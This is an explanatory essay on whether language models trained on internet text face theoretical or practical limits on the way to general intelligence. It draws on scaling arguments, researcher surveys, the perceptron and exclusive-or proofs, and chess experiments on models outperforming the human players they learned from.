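# Are language models trained on internet text limited in theory, and is that limit also a practical one?

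## How language models are trained, and what it means to fit web text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these networks on much of the public internet and use them to build chatbots, coding assistants and research tools. Researchers disagree about whether this method can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as the ability to learn and perform well across the range of tasks humans can do, including new ones.

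Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and until 2025 a leading scientist at Meta, thinks it cannot. In February 2026 he called large language models a dead end on that path, according to *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* in the Hindustan Times. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues nearly the opposite, that simple networks become steadily more intelligent as their size, data and computing power grow, and that general intelligence may need little else.

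Sceptics often conflate the claim that training language models on internet text cannot produce general intelligence in principle, however much data and computing power it uses, with the claim that work on this method will stall in practice. Both claims usually start from the idea that training fits a model to text, so it helps to know what that fitting involves.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She left the water in the freezer and it turned to ice." The network receives everything through "turned to" and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives "ice" a probability of 0.8, its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits. If it gave "ice" a probability of only 0.05, the loss would be about 4.3 bits. The training procedure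 then slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "ice" more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the next token in the text.

The average of these losses over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability the model gave to that token after reading the earlier ones. In practice the model can take only a limited stretch of earlier text into account at one time, its context window. Over a very large body of text the loss approaches a sum of two terms:

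$$L(\theta) \approx H(P) + D_{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no predictor can have a lower average loss. The other term measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the source P, and is zero only when the two match. So the best possible result of this kind of training is a model that gives every continuation the same probability it has in the source.

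*The Scaling Hypothesis* roughly describes what a network has to learn as its prediction error, measured in bits per character, falls. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning letter and space frequencies lowers this to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Later gains look tiny. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always picks correctly, though any reader would notice the mistakes at once. People doing the same prediction task reach about 0.7 bits. The essay places the errors a fluent model still makes, such as losing track of whether a character is alive or dead, in the remaining gap between the model and people.

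The average loss is therefore a poor guide to particular abilities. Hard reasoning may decide very few tokens in a corpus and so barely affect the average. In the formula the essay uses for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, loss is proportional to computing power raised to −0.048, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lowers loss by about 28%. The curve is smooth and has held over a wide range, but it doesn't show which skills appear at which point. The essay answers "I don't know" to the question of what a further drop of roughly 30% would bring.

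### From base model to working system

This stage produces a base model, which continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. All the training after this stage is called post-training. Developers usually begin it by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates answers and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The rewards may come from human raters or from a program that checks whether code runs.

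Most products also surround the model with software. AAAI (2025), a panel report on the future of AI from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes systems that search for relevant documents before answering and use calculators and factual databases to check what they write. The surrounding software runs these tools and puts the results in the context window, where the model processes them like any other text.

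The weights normally stay fixed while people use the system, but its behaviour can still change with the text in its prompt. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, was trained only to predict the next token of internet text. When its prompt included a few worked examples, it could unscramble anagrams, translate or do some arithmetic without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the new skill lasts only while the examples remain in the context window.

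A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers, uses the same context window. Each token becomes input for the next one, so a long chain allows many more steps of computation than an immediate answer and keeps partial results available for later steps.

"A model trained on internet text" can mean a base model, or a system that adds post-training, tools and room to write out intermediate steps. An argument that holds for the base model may not hold for the system.

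### Three readings of "fitting the semantic space"

Sceptics often say that a language model merely fits the semantic space of web text. That phrase has at least three meanings, and people switch between them.

Fitting web text can mean matching the probabilities of strings, so that the model gives each continuation of a text the right probability. The loss function sets this goal, which concerns only the model's outputs and doesn't limit what the network must compute to produce them. If the text contains enough sums, a table of memorised answers becomes enormous, and a network that has learned to add predicts better with fewer parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes this argument and concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

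The same essay gives good reasons to doubt that training would ever get that far. Training might require more text than exists, or the network might keep learning surface facts without learning the reasoning beneath them. Even a perfect match to web text would leave a gap, because the web determines probabilities only for the kinds of beginnings that occur on it. Given a prompt unlike any of those, the model could respond well or badly, depending on how the network generalises.

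On another reading, the model's internal geometry captures how concepts relate. Networks represent words and passages as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Points for related words tend to lie near each other, and some directions correspond to relations. In a well-known example from earlier word models, taking the step from "France" to "Paris" but starting at "Italy" leads to a point near "Rome". Researchers can measure how far this holds in a given network, and for which concepts. But capturing how concepts relate does not limit what a system can do with them. The space also contains points that correspond to no phrase anyone has written, and the geometry does not prevent a network from using them.

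The remaining reading is that the model can only recombine concepts already in the text. If so, any idea that no recombination yields is by definition out of reach, however large the model. How much this excludes depends on what counts as recombining. Every computer program recombines a small set of basic instructions, so in that broad sense the limit excludes almost nothing. If recombining means only shallow rearrangement of familiar phrases, the limit is severe, but neither the loss function nor the geometry implies that language models are confined to this, so anyone who claims they are needs other evidence.

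### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the central sceptical argument looks like this:

1. Training can at best fit the text.
2. The text holds only part of what general intelligence needs.
3. Nothing else in the system supplies the rest.
4. So the system cannot become generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning between steps. The most likely word is "fit". If it means matching probabilities, premise 1 is close to a mathematical fact about the training of base models. But the conclusion then needs more than the observation that text leaves things out, because a good predictor may have to work out what the writers never spelled out. If "fit" means recombining the training text, premise 1 nearly establishes the sceptic's conclusion, but it is then the claim in dispute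 rather than a fact about the loss function.

People disagree about Premise 2 because they differ on what it means for text to "hold" something. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI (systems that perceive and act in the physical world) argues that text lacks the mundane knowledge everyone takes for granted and that only interaction can provide it. Branwen's essay treats logic, causality and object permanence as implicit in what people write, so a model must recover them to predict well. Both sides can agree that the web seldom states that a cup stays on the table when you look away, but they disagree about whether a model can infer this from millions of stories about cups.

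Premise 3 is true of a base model almost by construction, since prediction is all the training it has had. For a complete system it is a demanding empirical claim, because it has to cover reinforcement learning, tools, chains of thought and whatever people put into the context window. LeCun's wording is more careful than many summaries of it. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text", after he compared the volume of public text with what a young child sees. Because he says "only", his statement doesn't cover a system that also learns from the results of its actions, though he has separate objections to such systems.

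Some sceptics do not rely on this argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that the basic problem is the use of large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. In his view, these circuits are enormous, yet represent many concepts only approximately and with gaps. If he is right, better data would not fix the problem. The four-step argument does not depend on his claim.

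### What counts as general intelligence

Premise 2 also depends on what general intelligence needs, and the definitions differ a great deal.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In 2019, François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test abstract reasoning, proposed measuring it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Forecasters tend to prefer a test based on work. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes an expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

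A system that did nearly every office job superbly, but needed an expensive new round of training for each new occupation, would pass the panel's test. It would do badly by Chollet's measure, because it would need huge amounts of experience to acquire its skills. McCarthy's definition can't be applied until someone specifies which goals count. LeCun complains that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. That matters a great deal if the goals include moving about a house, but hardly at all if the test covers only desk work.

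LeCun objects to the word "general". He told an audience in February 2026 that humans are "extremely specialised" and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine problems outside their own understanding, and that computers already beat them at chess and route planning. His objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't refute the sceptical argument, because one can replace "general" with "human-level" in each premise, as LeCun himself does.

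Public claims about how close AGI is also depend on how the speaker defines it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had in mind nearly any intellectual task a person does on a computer, judged the field "70 to 80% there". Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes the forecast hard to grade a year later.

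A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which had 1,580 usable responses from December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. These dates are 56 years apart, though one would expect them to be close, since occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suspects that the definitions and the framing of the questions contribute to it.

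### What researchers believed when asked

The figure sceptics cite most often comes from the survey that accompanied the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Fortune (2025) used nearly the same wording, but Live Science described the question as being about "the scaling up of large language models". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also names language models, although the article itself discusses existing AI systems in general.

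The difference matters because "current AI approaches" includes far more than language models, while "scaling up" covers only doing more of the same. A researcher who expects language models to succeed after one important change to their memory could honestly answer "very unlikely". The answer also doesn't show whether the obstacle is theoretical or a lack of money and data.

It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They chose which themes to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, 79% said that perceptions of AI do not match reality, but only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, had answered that theme, and the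 chapter warns of self-selection. Live Science reported the 79% as a share of all respondents, and may well have done the same with the 76%. If the response rate for the AGI theme was in the same range as for these other themes, the 76% is based on between 150 and 260 answers.

The result is still lopsided, and the panel's reasons went beyond text. According to The Decoder, its members pointed to weak long-term planning, the inability to learn continuously, the lack of human-like episodic memory, and gaps in causal reasoning. But the responses date from before the spring of 2025. Some respondents cited the absence of the rumoured GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.

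In a smaller, more recent survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. The 52.4% figure does not show a fall from 76%, because the two surveys differed in their questions, samples and answer choices. Cybernews defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside the system's original training, and 22.3% of respondents said such a system already exists.

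About 66% of respondents said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% said it needs a breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must hold both views. Those researchers expect the missing idea to be found soon, and their doubt about current methods tells us little about how long they think AGI will take.

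## The difference between a theoretical limit and a practical one

A theoretical limit is a result that a given kind of system cannot reach with any amount of data and computing power. A practical limit is a result that a system cannot reach with the data, computing power, money and time that will be available. Either limit can make a line of work a dead end. The work is a theoretical dead end if its method cannot reach the goal, and a practical dead end if pursuing the method does not bring the goal any nearer. Work on a theoretical dead end may still bring the goal nearer, if people learn from it how to build a method that can reach the goal.

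### What a claim of a limit has to fix

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as a proof that nobody can solve a particular problem "as described in the claim". It surveys dozens of such theorems and finds that some are very specific or depend on unstated assumptions, which restricts where they apply. To understand what a claimed limit covers, readers need to know which system it concerns, what resources that system may use, and what goal it supposedly cannot reach.

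The claim that language models cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers may well be right about a base model that must answer at once. It is much weaker for a model that can write out the long multiplication in its chain of thought. A system that passes the numbers to a calculator only has to copy the digits correctly. It is hardest to set limits on a whole research programme, because the researchers can change the method when it fails.

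Resources matter as much. Saying that a model can't learn something from any amount of text is a far stronger claim than saying it can't learn it from the text that exists, or at a price anyone will pay. Brcic and Yampolskiy put results that depend on limited memory and computing power in a separate category, which they call intractability.

The goal matters because many proofs concern perfect performance. The survey includes a theorem from control theory that the simplest of the best possible controllers must mirror the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a controller can be good enough without being the best possible, and the theorem does not cover such controllers.

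### Four combinations

Some tasks are possible both in theory and in practice. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network, gives the example of deciding whether a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. A figure is not convex exactly when some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it. A machine can therefore check each set of three points independently and accept the figure if no set fails. The number of sets grows only as the cube of the number of points.

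Other goals are possible in theory but not achievable in practice. Chess is a finite game, so a computer could in theory find perfect play by working backwards from every final position. But chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that examined 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to get through them all.

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, does the same for prediction. It considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of bits, each written as a program for a universal computer U, and gives shorter programs more weight:

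$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that only add bits to one already counted. The predicted probability that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). If a computable process generates the sequence, however complicated, the expected squared errors of these predictions have a finite sum over the infinite sequence, so the errors shrink towards zero.

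No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can answer questions of that kind. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close the estimate is. So Solomonoff induction succeeds in principle only if infinite computing power is allowed.

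Minsky and Papert found the same weakness in the perceptron convergence theorem, which guarantees that a simple training rule will eventually find correct weights if they exist. They called this guarantee vacuous, because a machine with a finite number of settings could also find the weights by trying every one. The rule's value depends on how much faster it is than blind search, and for some geometric tasks they showed that the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. A proof can therefore also establish a practical limit, if it shows how quickly the required time grows.

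A method can also fail in principle and work in practice, but only at a slightly easier task, because a system cannot do with limited resources what it cannot do with unlimited ones. A chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimates who is winning will misjudge some positions, so it cannot guarantee perfect play, but it still beats every human. A smaller example comes from *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 chapter on training neural networks. The units in its networks could not output exactly 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained them towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

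The remaining combination is failure both in principle and in practice, which more data, computing power or time cannot fix. The best-known case in the history of AI is a single-layer network trained to compute exclusive-or.

### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

A perceptron, the device that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, makes decisions by weighted voting. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Exclusive-or asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a perceptron that receives them directly answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b sets the threshold. The course notes *Limitations & Breakthroughs* write out what the four possible inputs require:

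- (0,0) must give no, so b < 0.
- (0,1) must give yes, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- (1,0) must give yes, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- (1,1) must give no, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. But the condition for (1,1) requires it to be less than zero, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. The training data already contains all four possible inputs, so a lack of data did not cause the failure.

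The result depends on the perceptron's inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues note that the same network could solve the problem if it had a third input that was on whenever the other two were.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied a more general question than this fact about exclusive-or, which people often use to sum up the book. Their perceptrons apply a set of small detectors to a picture, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about part of it, and then take a weighted vote on the answers. Minsky and Papert asked which properties of a picture such a machine can recognise if each detector covers only a limited part. Without some restriction on the detectors, the question would be trivial, because one of them could compute the answer by itself.

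Their main example was connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. They first considered machines that accept a figure only if all the detectors agree. They proved that no such machine can recognise connectedness if each detector looks at no more than a fixed number of points, however large the picture. Then they allowed weighted voting, which is more powerful, and proved a new theorem for detectors that each see only a small patch.

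That second proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Altering either end alone joins the pieces, but altering both leaves the figure in two pieces. Let s be the perceptron's total for the first figure minus the threshold. Altering the left end changes the total by L, and altering the right end changes it by R. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so altering both changes the total by L + R. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + L > 0 and s + R > 0. The first two conditions imply that L is positive. Adding L to s + R therefore gives a positive number, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

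The book extends the result to detectors that can look anywhere but only at a limited number of points. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, some detectors would each have to look at many hundreds of points. Such a machine could exist in principle, but its detectors would no longer be local in any useful sense, and a randomly chosen set of them would be very unlikely to include the right ones. Computing parity (whether the number of black points is odd) is harder still, because at least one detector has to look at all the points.

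### How networks with more layers escaped

Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network that solves exclusive-or with one hidden unit, which is a unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5.

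| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The impossibility proof relied on each input having the same effect regardless of the other's value. In this network, turning on x₁ raises the output unit's total by 1 when x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is on. The theorem about single-layer networks is still true, but it doesn't apply to this network.

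Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train a hidden layer. The existing training rule adjusted the weights by comparing each output with the correct answer, and hidden units have no correct answer to compare with. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that extending their networks to more layers would be "sterile", but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

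The 1986 chapter rejected it. Its method, now known as backpropagation, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. It then calculates an error signal δ for each hidden unit from the units that it feeds:

$$\delta_j = f'(\text{net}_j)\sum_k \delta_k\, w_{kj}$$

Here w_kj is the weight from hidden unit j to unit k, and f′ is the slope of the curve at unit j's current total input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from. The calculation works back from the output layer by layer and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Rumelhart and colleagues mention that LeCun had studied a roughly similar scheme in 1985.

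Rumelhart and colleagues could not guarantee that backpropagation would solve every solvable problem, because training can settle on weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. They reported that in practice it found a solution in virtually every case they tried.

Those cases were tiny, and Papert was unimpressed. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he noted that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn exclusive-or. He and Minsky suspected that the approach rested on toy problems and would scale very badly. They were predicting a practical limit, and later experience went against them. GPT-3, a vastly larger network, learned by a later form of the same procedure, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* reported in 2020 that its performance was still improving with size, about as people had expected from smaller models.

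### How much the book slowed research

*Perceptrons* is usually blamed for stopping research on neural networks for more than a decade. Papert agreed that people had read the book as a proof that the approach was dead, but said that it "really demonstrated something much less than this". He said that more than half of the book is about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He also admitted that the work was partly hostile, since he and Minsky thought that money and effort were going into misguided applications.

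The sociologist Mikel Olazaran put more weight on institutions. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argued that people came to see the proofs as fatal to perceptrons because a rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, was then establishing itself and securing resources. The essay *The Perceptron Controversy* blames technical obstacles to scaling, which backpropagation later removed.

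People also disagree about whether the hardware of the time would have been good enough. Papert thought the demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run in 1970. In an online discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer replied in effect that neural networks would have needed too much expensive circuitry, because they use every weight for every answer. Another participant estimated that a well-known backgammon network of the 1990s took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, which special circuits from the 1960s might have done in a day or two. These are rough calculations for a machine nobody built, but they suggest that the missing training method held the field back at least as much as the theorems did.

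### When an extension becomes a different method

A single perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, but a network of two perceptron-like units can. A method that fails alone can therefore be most of what a successful system needs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* takes this view of GPT-3's relation to general intelligence, describing GPT-3 as "not the whole picture, but a big part". Minsky came to hold a similar view of AI in general. According to *Logical vs. Analogical*, he wanted to build systems from diverse components, some neural networks and some symbolic programs. A proof that a method falls short alone does not show that the method is useless. A critic would have to show that it contributes little even in combination with other things.

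Proving that a system cannot do something also does not prove that every modest extension of it will fail. Minsky and Papert justified part of that broader claim by defining a stronger machine and proving a new theorem about it, but they were wrong about the extension for which they had only an intuition. Papert later described two attitudes to a new network that is not quite a perceptron. Enthusiasts assume it lacks the perceptron's faults until someone finds them, while the rigorous approach is to assume it has them until someone rules them out. That caution is sensible for anyone who wants to claim that the new network works, but a claim that it will fail needs its own evidence.

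Whether an extension counts as a different method depends more on whether the reason for the original limit still holds than on how much engineering the extension took. Perceptrons were limited because they simply add up separate pieces of evidence, and a hidden unit changes that. One hidden unit is a small addition, and backpropagation changes each weight by a formula of exactly the same form as the older rule, but together they removed a theoretical limit.

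By this test, the same addition to a model can matter a lot for one argument and little for another. Suppose a critic says that a language model cannot solve long problems because it performs only a fixed amount of computation before it answers. A chain of thought removes that reason. If the critic says instead that the training text lacks some essential information, a chain of thought by itself doesn't answer the objection, because it brings in no new observations. Neither argument depends on whether people still call the result a "language model".

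The table sets out what each kind of claim predicts.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This system cannot reach the goal (theoretical limit) | More data and computing power will never be enough, and any system that succeeds will contain something else | A flaw in the proof, or a system of this kind that reaches the goal |
| No modest extension can reach it either | Every system in a stated family of extensions will fail | One member of the family that succeeds |
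| This system cannot reach the goal with what will be available (practical limit) | The cost of success will stay above what people can supply | Cheaper computing, new data or better training that closes the gap |
| Work on this method will not bring the goal nearer (practical dead end) | Systems that succeed will owe little to the method | A successful system that uses the method as a part, or that people built with its help |

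## Whether learning from human writing caps a model at human knowledge

One argument for a theoretical limit starts from the fact that people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. A model that fitted this text perfectly would write what people would write, and people cannot write down knowledge they lack. The model could therefore never know more than people do, and more data and computing power would only bring it closer to the human level.

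Several researchers hold some version of this view. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI cannot generate genuinely new knowledge because it predicts from data, while people reason from theories. The Decoder's *Large language models are powerful imitators but not innovators* reports on a study that describes the models as cultural technologies that can mimic millions of authors but cannot innovate. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, leading reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver also see a ceiling on systems built from human data, partly because good data will run out. A shortage of data would be a practical limit, whereas the argument above would apply even with unlimited text.

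Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, remarked that he had found little technical discussion of whether human performance is a ceiling for imitators. A year later Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a theorem that supports part of the argument. They consider k experts who answer the same questions, where each answer in the training data is equally likely to come from any of them. A perfect imitator gives every possible answer its average probability across the experts. If it then picks answers with exactly those probabilities, its average score R is the average of the experts' scores:

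$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert, even with unlimited data and a network that can fit anything.

The theorem depends on assumptions about who answers which questions and how the model picks its answers, and changing either can remove the ceiling. It also compares the model with individual experts. A model that matched the best expert in every field would know more than any living person, so "people" in the ceiling argument has to mean all people combined. The theorem is also about what the model writes, and a model may need more skill to predict a text than its own writing shows.

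### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of the entry "8,051, 83, 97" could choose 83 and 97 first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,051 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the factors reliably.

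Scientific papers present the same difficulty. Researchers run an experiment and write down the result, but a model given only the description of the method has to predict that result, which the researchers themselves may have been unable to do. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make, because a predictor has to model the writer well enough to expect each particular mistake. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who accurately plays a character's mistakes without being as error-prone herself.

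Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested whether networks learn inferences that the source of their data never makes. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader has to work out who the murderer is to predict the name the detective reveals at the end of a mystery, but the author could choose the murderer before starting to write.

In one of their experiments, a program generated a random row of 32 bits, applied a simple rule to it four times, and hid the first h bits of the original row. Networks saw the remaining bits and had to predict the output. Running the rule forwards is easy, but the networks had to infer which hidden bits were consistent with the output as each part of it appeared. Because the hidden bits were random, the lowest achievable loss was h bits. The networks reached it, so they had learned an inference missing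 from the program that generated the data. But the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as if they were testing all 2ʰ possibilities.

An easier version used random sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gave the probability of each symbol following another. The program hid part of the table from the network, which learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence itself. Again, the generating program did no estimating. These tasks are small and artificial, but they refute the general claim that a predictor can learn only the skills used to produce its data.

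### What the loss rewards and what training finds

Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, critics object that this compares a task with a level of ability. Chess is also "harder than being a human" in that nobody plays it perfectly. Defenders take him to mean only that lowering the loss still requires better inference after a model has passed the human level. On that reading Yudkowsky is right, but his argument does not show that training will produce a model that passes the human level.

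In Yudkowsky's own example, a perfect predictor would factor enormous numbers, but he says GPT obviously won't manage this for primes of significant size. No one knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, and if none exists, training cannot find one.

Even where a method exists, learning it may reduce the loss only slightly. A model that can predict which of two equally likely results an experiment produced saves one bit. A paper of 40,000 characters contains about 28,000 bits even at the 0.7 bits per character that people achieve, so a model could easily save more by predicting style or spelling better. *The Scaling Hypothesis* adds that some problems occur too rarely for a network to do more than memorise the answers. It argues that networks learn general methods from problems that are related but not too similar. A skill that matters in only a few unrelated texts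 may never develop.

Some evidence suggests that models learn part of the skill needed to predict the results sections of papers. The Queensland University of Technology describes a study in which GPT-4 was often good at ranking the likely effects of different experimental treatments but estimated those effects at about twice their real size. People can sometimes rank treatments too, so this does not show that GPT-4 predicts better than people do. A stricter test would be to ask a model trained only on text from before a cutoff year about later discoveries.

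A model with superhuman skill might also not show it when someone prompts it in the usual way. If a prompt contains the title and opening lines of an amateur's proof of a famous unsolved conjecture, the best prediction is a proof with an error, because almost every such document contains one. This is true even for a model that could do better. When a prompt describes a new experiment and asks for the result, however, the best prediction is what will really happen. Prompting and post-training can change what a model writes, but they can only bring out skills that the model has.

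### How a model can beat each of its teachers

A model can also outperform its teachers without any hidden skill, if it does not pick answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower values shift probability towards the likelier answers:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

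At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two answers' probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which is in effect the most common answer among the people who wrote its training data.

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

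$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

A model that learned all three advisers' answers perfectly would be right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 64.8% of the time near zero, where it would be better than any of the three. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The gain depends on the advisers making different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty book and always answer alike, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like each of them. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each adviser gets four of ten questions wrong, and their twelve mistakes fall in pairs on six questions, the majority is right only 40% of the time. A low temperature therefore removes individual mistakes but keeps common misconceptions, and may make them more frequent.

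### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on chess, using about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained several small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next character in a game's written record. Each network had 50 million weights and was trained only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers did not give the networks the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

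The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, whose ratings they had estimated on Lichess. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

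Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move tends to be sound.

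The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They found that the moves people chose in common positions varied less as the maximum rating rose. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not be a noisy version of someone rated 2000, since both the good and the bad moves come from a similar understanding of the game. The measurements mostly cover openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely recur. Another possible explanation is that such a small network could not play better than about 1500 without seeing the board, since the other two models both stopped near that rating.

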